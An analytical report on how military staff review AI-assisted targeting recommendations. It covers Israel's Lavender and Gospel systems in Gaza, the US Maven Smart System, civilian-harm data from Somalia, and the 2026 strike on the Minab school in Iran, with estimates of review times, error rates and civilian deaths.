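An obvious objection to the experiments is that participants could approve the wrong strike without killing anyone, and had nobody waiting for their next decision. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. The Australian researchers who ran the rifle-and-camera simulation make a similar criticism of earlier work in their article for the Australian Army Research Centre, which contrasts studies that rely on surveys alone with simulations in which researchers can watch what people do. *Black Box Warfare* falls somewhere between the two, since it had a realistic interface but recorded decisions about hypothetical strikes.

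Being studied may also have changed those decisions. People who know that researchers are interested in military AI might want to appear careful about it. Shereshevsky writes of a gap "between the groups", which suggests that each participant saw recommendations from only one source. If so, it would have been harder for them to work out what the researchers were comparing, but an AI recommendation in a wartime survey could still have made them wary.

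The preference for human sources could still persist in war. Fatigue or pressure from above could raise approval of recommendations from both sources equally, leaving the gap about the same. The gap would close if pressure led officers to approve nearly everything. After months of using the AI, officers might also judge its recommendations more favourably than the participants did, or less favourably if they had seen it fail.

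Time pressure could lead officers to approve more strikes or fewer, depending on what happens to a recommendation that nobody has time to check. If unchecked recommendations lapse, a rushed and sceptical officer will approve fewer strikes. If a commander expects a certain number of strikes by morning, the same officer may approve recommendations that they would have questioned in a survey. Serhan (2024) reports in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets. This is compatible with the experiments, because the officers may have trusted human analysts even more, or worked under conditions that made it hard to act on their doubts.

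The experiments also depend on participants knowing where a recommendation came from. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders omitted how the intelligence had been derived. In many real cases an analyst would also review the AI's nomination before passing it on, so the approving officer might see only the analyst's name. An officer who would have discounted the AI's advice can't do so without knowing it came from an AI.

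## Lavender and Gospel: reviewing AI-assisted targets in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. In the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israeli intelligence staff used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets. Most public information about how officers reviewed the results comes from anonymous soldiers who spoke to journalists, and the Israeli military rejects much of it.

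### What each program does

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines data such as intercepted communications and satellite images to point analysts to buildings, tunnels and launch sites that may have a military use. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) accepts that Gospel suggests physical objects for analysts to research. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, reported that Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during an 11-day war in 2021. A member of the targeting unit told the reporters that staff had no time to examine targets in depth and that what counted was how many they generated.

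Lavender deals with people, and +972 Magazine and the IDF disagree about what it is. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on accounts from six intelligence officers, describes a machine-learning program that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

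The New York Times account was closer to the military's description. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) cites 16 soldiers and officials who described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a database can also hold a score. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The published quotations don't name Lavender, but they are hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it makes such predictions.

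How much a listing proves matters more to a reviewer. An old phone number in a plain database can get the wrong person killed if officers treat the entry as confirmation. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes held outdated information.

### From a name to a strike

In earlier wars, according to +972's sources, only senior militants were targets for attack at home, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever their rank. The sources describe a much shorter process for the junior ones:

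1. Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases.
2. About two weeks into the war, the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence.
3. An officer confirmed that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant a mistake.
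4. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when the person seemed to have come home.
5. Officers compared the collateral damage estimate with the number of civilian deaths the rules then allowed.

The figure of 20 seconds per name comes from one senior officer, whom the article calls B., though several sources described the check that the target was male. B. said he handled dozens of names a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Even 60 names a day would have taken him only 20 minutes, so the number of names alone can't explain why he spent so little time on each. He said the short check became the protocol once staff saw that the system was right most of the time.

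### What the numbers imply

At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. Reviewing each of them once for 20 seconds would have taken one officer about 206 hours. The Washington Post later reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre early in the war. The table shows how much time longer reviews would have taken if all 300 had shared the work equally.

| Time per name | Total staff time | Time per soldier |
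|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 62 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 617 hours |

Spending half an hour on each name would have taken each soldier about five 12-hour shifts. The same people also had to examine Gospel's suggestions and locate homes, so their total workload would have been heavier. But the military could probably have made time for more than 20 seconds per name if its commanders had wanted it, whereas investigating every name for five hours would have taken the whole centre more than seven weeks.

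If the 10% error rate in the sample held for the whole list of 37,000, and no later check removed any wrong names, about 3,700 names would be wrong. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The number of people wrongly marked at the peak was probably higher than 3,700. +972 reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. For 90% of the 37,000 to be militants, Lavender would have had to mark all 30,000 of them and another 3,300 from Islamic Jihad, but only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. B. said the total depended on where staff set the threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. He also said that when targets ran short, the military attacked people with lower scores. Those people were the most likely to have been wrongly marked, and a sample taken at a higher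 threshold would not show how many of them were.

The people who checked the sample also looked for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its armed wing. According to someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a police officer as a correct result.

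None of this shows how many people died because of a wrong name on the list. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November, so it can't have bombed everyone on the list by then. B. spoke of thousands of people killed through the automated process, but the article gives no count. Its sources also seem to disagree about timing. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but the general approval came after about two weeks.

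### A check for one kind of mistake

Listening for a man's voice is an independent check that overturns almost no correct recommendations, so it can only reduce the error rate. But it tests only the person's sex. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would have passed all of those.

If women made up one in ten of the wrong names, the check would remove 370 of the 3,700 and leave 3,330, so about 9% of the remaining names would still be wrong.

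A strike can also go wrong when the target has been correctly identified. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between assessing a strike and carrying it out. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Checking his location again might have prevented this, but spending longer on whether he was a valid target would not have.

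### The military's answer

The IDF published its fullest account of Gospel and Lavender in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It says it is completely false that the programs select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law. It says the programs help analysts find relevant information, which makes the analysts' work more precise and less prone to error.

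Under the procedures it describes, a trained analyst must identify every target and independently examine the basis of any suggestion from Gospel. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. A commander decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. Nobody may treat a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient proof that they are a militant. On this account, Lavender's list can't be a kill list, because an analyst still has to identify each target.

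The IDF's statements describe what the rules require, while +972's sources described what they and their colleagues did. Officers may have broken the rules, or commanders may have relaxed them for a time. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Records of such cases would be good evidence for its account, but the IDF's statements cite none, and they give no review times, rejection rates or accuracy figures. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

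The commander's decision is a safeguard only if the commander can judge the intelligence. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) argues that commanders already understood too little about how traditional intelligence is produced to supervise it well, and are even less able to challenge an algorithm.

### What later reporting found

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, reports that many analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, a process that took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, validating a Lavender prediction required two pieces of intelligence from human sources, and the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction.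 Another person said that at certain times the only required check was that the target was male.

Kingsley also found large differences between units. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit, while the military insisted that officers always verified the automated systems' output.

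*US giants supplied Israel with AI models*, a February 2025 Associated Press investigation published by Ahram Online, reports that intercepted calls in a person's profile show who called whom and when, but listening to the audio or reading a translation takes an extra step. The military says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. One intelligence officer said he had still seen targeting mistakes.

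The later reports therefore support +972's account that reviewers in some places checked only whether a target was male, but not that this was the practice everywhere. They don't confirm the 20-second figure. They also aren't fully independent evidence, because the sources are anonymous and some of the same officers may have spoken to more than one news organisation.

### Were the seconds-long decisions real?

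In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's investigation for this.

That investigation supports part of their claim, because if vetting took at least three minutes, 20 seconds can't have been the general rule. But the same article describes strikes with no corroboration and periods when staff had to confirm only the target's sex, a check unlikely to take three minutes. The accounts are consistent if some units reviewed junior suspects in seconds early in the war while others took minutes or hours.

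The footnote is more convincing about commanders, where +972's own sources support it. They said the military measured an error rate, found it acceptable and told officers to act on the lists. One said that an officer might not be sure about a particular name, but "you know that statistically it's fine". A deliberate choice by commanders would also explain why the reviews were brief.

### Who else was in the building

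Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which the Times reviewed, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt before approving a strike, and the limit rarely reached ten. The IDF acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its forces had followed the law. It also denies approving strikes by category without assessing each one.

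This limit affects how much a better review of names could have achieved. If 100 strikes targeted people from a list that was 90% accurate, and each strike was permitted to kill up to 20 bystanders, the rules would allow 2,000 bystander deaths. A perfect reviewer would remove the ten wrong names, sparing ten misidentified people and up to 200 bystanders. The remaining 90 strikes could still kill 1,800 bystanders, far more than the number of deaths the list's errors would cause. These figures are the maximum permitted, not estimates of how many people died.

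The collateral damage estimate often came from a formula as well. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers routinely used a simple model, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the surrounding area. If a quarter of a sector's residents remained, officers would count four people in a house that had held 16 before the war.

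Before the war, 16 people lived in the Malaka family's house in Gaza City. Most people had left the district by November 2023, but dozens of relatives had moved into the house. By the surviving brothers' count, 52 people were inside when Israel bombed the street, and at least 42 of them died. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so the house might have looked empty even to someone tracing the residents' phones.

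A soldier told the Post that his unit used software that showed a green light for buildings at or below 25% occupancy, which was low enough for the case to go to a commander. An officer who followed that light conscientiously could still have been badly wrong, because the model did not account for phones without power or children without phones. Air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, which would have been an independent check, but little or no action followed for at least several weeks, according to the internal assessments.

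### Personal bias or an order

An officer who believes, on good evidence, that a list is 90% accurate and obeys an order to accept the 10% error rate is not showing automation bias, because the officer has not misjudged the program. The order may be reckless, and the legal duty to verify targets still applies. Kahn and colleagues similarly regard uncritical acceptance as human error unless standard procedures require operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking.

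Much of the testimony points to policy. +972's sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's decision essentially as an order. One thought checking was worth an officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. If officers had simply trusted the program, they would have had little reason to check senior names more carefully. Five officers told Kingsley that many staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and B. said superiors shouted at them to bring more. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI accelerates institutional pressures that long predate it, which fits this account.

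Some of the testimony does sound like growing personal reliance. B. said staff at first checked that the machine had not become confused, but stopped once they relied on it. The West Point paper cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In the experiments quoted by Schneier, Israeli personnel were reluctant to approve strikes recommended by an AI, but reluctant officers may still obey an order.

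Commanders can overrely on a program too. If they approved Lavender based on one sample, allowed lower thresholds and kept assuming it was 90% accurate, they trusted it more than their evidence justified. Their subordinates could then have followed instructions faithfully while the organisation as a whole showed automation bias. Better feedback might have exposed the problem, but 11 officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

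### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence would be the dated orders and procedures that each unit had in October and November 2023. If these documents required officers to accept Lavender's names after checking the target's sex, the short reviews were policy. If they required two sources and officers ignored that rule, commanders either tolerated the breach or failed to notice it.

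Computer logs could show how long each officer spent on a name and whether they opened the raw intelligence. If an order caused the short reviews, review times should have dropped across a unit on the day the order took effect and risen when commanders withdrew it. If individual officers relied too much on Lavender, review times would more likely have fallen gradually and varied widely between officers with the same instructions and workload. If superiors reprimanded officers who wanted to look further for slowing the work, their colleagues' speed reveals little about how much those colleagues trusted Lavender.

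Investigators would also need to re-examine a random sample of names at each threshold, including names that officers rejected, to measure the program's error rate and see whether reviewers caught its mistakes. Interviews could establish what officers believed at the time. One officer might have overestimated the list, thinking it was 99% accurate. Another might have known that about one name in ten was wrong and approved them all, applying a tolerance for error that they or someone else had set.

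The differences between units in Kingsley's reporting suggest that each unit's commander may have decided how much proof was enough, rather than the high command or individual officers. If so, investigators who compared only the high command's written rules with one officer's behaviour would miss the commander who set the standard.

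## The Maven Smart System in American targeting staffs

American targeting staffs use the Maven Smart System to gather intelligence on one map, mark possible targets and send a chosen target through approval to the unit that will fire. Officials and researchers have described its screens and speed in some detail, but they have published much less about how often its detections are wrong or how often users reject them.

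### From drone video to a targeting platform

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse the video with machine learning. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. Its early models used computer vision to find and label objects in images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military introduced them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

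Cukor wanted faster video analysis, but he also wanted to deliver AI straight to military operations. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that much of his fight was to do this by going around the intelligence side of the military. The Maven Smart System does deliver AI straight to operations, which may also mean that fewer intelligence specialists question a detection before it reaches the people planning attacks.

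The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, first tried Maven in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the test did not go especially well. Soldiers and software engineers then reworked the system in 90-day cycles, tied to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon that ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 all the combatant commands, the major headquarters that run American operations, had licences.

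### What a user sees and can refuse

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description of the screens. Together with the two CSET papers on the system, it suggests a sequence like this:

1. The software combines data feeds such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command's version had 179 of them in 2024.
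2. Computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst reviews the label.
3. A user selects the target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The request goes up the chain of command.
5. Once a person approves, the software sends the target's details and the order to fire to the unit concerned.
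6. Staff watch the result through the same feeds and store a damage assessment.

People can reject a label, leave a detection unselected, choose another weapon, refuse approval or switch an algorithm off. These actions correct different mistakes. An analyst can see from the image under a yellow box that the "truck" is a shed, but the ranking of weapons in the next step provides no evidence about who is in a truck.

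The shared map could make verification easier, because an analyst can switch from video to radar on one screen. Before Maven, comparing sources might have meant collecting printouts from terminals in different places. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that users may assume the software has already cross-checked everything, and so check less themselves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) explains that the system also limits data and changes the display according to each user's role and clearance. An approving officer may therefore see less of the underlying evidence than the analyst did.

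Language models have extended the software's work from identifying objects to judging intent. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret what an adversary means to do, suggest courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A reviewer can check in seconds whether the software has identified a vehicle correctly, but checking a statement that 40 vehicle movements indicate preparations for an attack would mean going back through the movements, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

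### What the speed figures count

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff needed to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell | Army exercises |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed | An Army goal |
| 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the system can process | Manson's reporting |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets struck at the start of the 2026 war with Iran | US Central Command |

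The comparison between 20 and 2,000 people comes from Probasco's study of how the corps developed the system. She writes that it matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history. The study is based on interviews and her team's observation of one exercise, and it has no figures for how many targets either cell got wrong. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy trying to hide, and all its technology was two decades older. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, so if the count of 20 leaves them out, the saving in labour is smaller, though still very large.

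The Army's goal would leave little time for each decision. If a cell of 20 made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of staff time, including time for any second opinion.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) repeats Manson's figures of 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book for a fivefold gain in speed from language models, so the daily figures and the fivefold gain may come from the same claim. Both describe what the system can process, and a processed target may never be attacked.

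The strikes on Iran, in the same war as the strike on a school in Minab, show that American forces can now attack at this pace, but not how much of the pace came from AI. Manson herself told Hendrix that the first day's total did not have to result from AI. Aircraft, munitions and target lists prepared before the war would also have affected that total.

### Speed, review time and accuracy

CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible because much of the time saved was not spent on judgement. Cukor estimated in 2026 that, before these tools, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

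Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 collecting data and three analysing it. If software cut the collecting to seven minutes, the analyst could handle ten times as many targets without shortening the analysis. But the official in Manson's book described the fivefold gain as coming on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Working fifty times as fast would leave two minutes per target, too little for the original three-minute analysis even if collecting the data took no time. To go that fast, the military would have to add analysts, shorten their analysis or let the language model do part of it. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but any similar split leads to the same problem.

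None of the figures measures accuracy, because a wrongly identified target adds as much to the total as a correct one. If 10% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they would accept 40 wrong targets a day at 1,000 proposals and 200 at 5,000. If the faster pace also halved the share of errors they catch, they would accept 350. To keep the number at 40 at the faster pace, with reviewers still catching 60%, the system's error rate would have to fall to 2%. A faster system might well be more accurate too, but someone would have to measure that separately.

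### "Accept, accept, accept"

Commanders present the system as a way to sort data for people, who still make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. But a person can make the final decision without checking the evidence for it.

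Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to favour it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little way to see why the software had flagged them. She argues that the ability to verify or cross-check potential targets is declining as the process speeds up.

This is one person's experience, and GZERO Media does not report how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, accepting them quickly was reasonable. He was also accepting potential targets, not ordering strikes, and the officers after him could still have rejected them.

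His clicks could still have weakened the later checks. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors together miss only 16%, but they miss every error if the first accepts everything and the second assumes the first looked carefully.

Other users came to doubt the system more selectively. Probasco reports that some soldiers at first thought AI was useless for artillery but changed their minds with experience. Operators later disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, which she regards as justified scepticism. Disabling an unreliable algorithm is calibrated reliance, but it would become algorithm aversion if operators left the algorithm off after engineers had fixed it.

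### When the detections fail

Maven's published accuracy figures are few and come from older versions. In one set of tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%.

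These percentages also don't distinguish wrong boxes from missed vehicles. A careful reviewer can reject a wrong box, but one who looks only at the boxes won't see a missed vehicle.

Even a 60% detection rate may be useful when nobody would otherwise look at the images. In 2022, a single analyst would have needed 85 years to review one day's images from Maxar's satellites. Algorithms can outdo people at identifying objects at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy (Modern War Institute, 2026). An analyst who uses the boxes to decide where to look gets this benefit at little risk, but the risk rises if the analyst treats a box as proof.

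Operators learned some of the system's limits by watching it fail. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with developers to improve it. Exercises are good for learning such limits because the organisers know where the practice targets are, while staff in war often lack such clear feedback.

The software's own confidence scores are a poor substitute for that feedback. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that developers generally lack tools to tell operators when an output is likely to be wrong. Frequent updates also make operators' experience out of date. An operator who has learned that one version mistakes tractors for rocket launchers may not know whether the next one does. Operators would have the same problem with a new language model. Maven's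 language functions had run on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon told its suppliers in 2026 to remove from their military products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

A correct detection can also lead to a strike on the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most surveillance was pointed at his compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that might otherwise have passed unnoticed, and the dispute is over whether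 the men in it were a threat.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm in Somalia?

Advocates of the programme argue that AI makes targeting more precise. Shabibi tested this claim using records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The developers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Maven's integration lead told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

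Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

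Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim that it caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the statement Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

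Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

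The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but chance could explain that. If the shares were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, the increase is about 6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest improvement or a serious deterioration.

Rule changes are a stronger rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that American forces could kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before they had to show a threat to the United States. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, reports that lower-ranking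 commanders could also authorise strikes. Each change would tend to produce more strikes, riskier strikes or both, whether or not AI was used.

The escalation also began before Maven arrived. An archived count on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page lists at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) includes cases of civilian casualties from October and November 2017.

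Later strike totals in Somalia changed more with the president than with the technology. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in under a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though the military kept and expanded Maven throughout his presidency.

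Splitting the data at March 2017 as well as December 2017 would help separate the two explanations. About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, so its average mixes two policies. If harm per strike had already risen by the summer of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after December, it would be more reasonable to suspect Maven, though with so few strikes only a large difference would be detectable.

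Official casualty figures would not settle the question either. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' concern that under the relaxed standards, the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon would have to release records of which strikes used the software. Even then, researchers would need to check whether commanders had used it mainly for harder cases.

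## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American targeting records still described the site as a military facility about ten years after it had become a school. The target had gone through the Maven Smart System at US Central Command, where some staff expected the software to flag outdated records.

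*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, is the most detailed account of the American side. It draws on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September 2026, after interviewing 73 people and studying satellite images, video and munitions. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It could therefore establish what happened in Minab more firmly than what American staff had known.

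### What the missiles hit

The UN fact-finding mission found that the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the mission counted at least 178 dead in two American strikes that day. Of those, 22 died in another town, Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.

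Amnesty International also counted 156 deaths. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total at no more than 168, the figure Iranian state media gave, according to AP (2026).

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded the school was "the intended point of impact" and that two missiles hit it a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the Iranian Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' compound next door. A Tomahawk missile flies to a target that staff have set in advance, so there was no pilot overhead who could have noticed a playground.

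### Ten years without a correction

In satellite images from 2013, the building and the Guard's base form one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

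In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded remarks about it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff use. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed the targets did not know this. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The published accounts don't explain why the analyst's remarks never led to a correction, and the Pentagon's investigators were examining that failure.

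Targeting officials may have missed the change because their satellite images were old. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that the images were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, because images taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the school had been open for three years. Either the images were older than reported, in which case newer ones would have fixed the problem, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school, in which case newer ones might not have helped.

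The old label was also partly right. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guard cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. An analyst who asked whether the Guard still used the compound would have found that it did, and might have thought this confirmed the target. To catch the error, the analyst would have had to ask who used this particular building.

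In a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. Bloomberg's account does not mention this. If the mission is correct, staff had a new reason to strike an old target. A recent report like this can make the whole file look current, even though it contains nothing about who else is in the building.

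### The final days

The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first strike, which officials told Bloomberg left less time to finalize the target list. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and explaining how each served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

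Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on the Minab file. The record had also been wrong for years, so staff could have corrected it long before the rush began.

Even a late check of the whole list was feasible with enough people. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to look at a recent image of a target and search for it online. Checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or 25 hours each for a team of ten. One person working 12 hours a day would need about three weeks.

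Central Command's civilian-harm team, which helped planners avoid killing civilians, had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such staff across the Pentagon by roughly 90%. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few posts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm programme had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

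Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so even a full-sized team might not have seen the file. The team's review had become routine but was not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A former Pentagon official, however, told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

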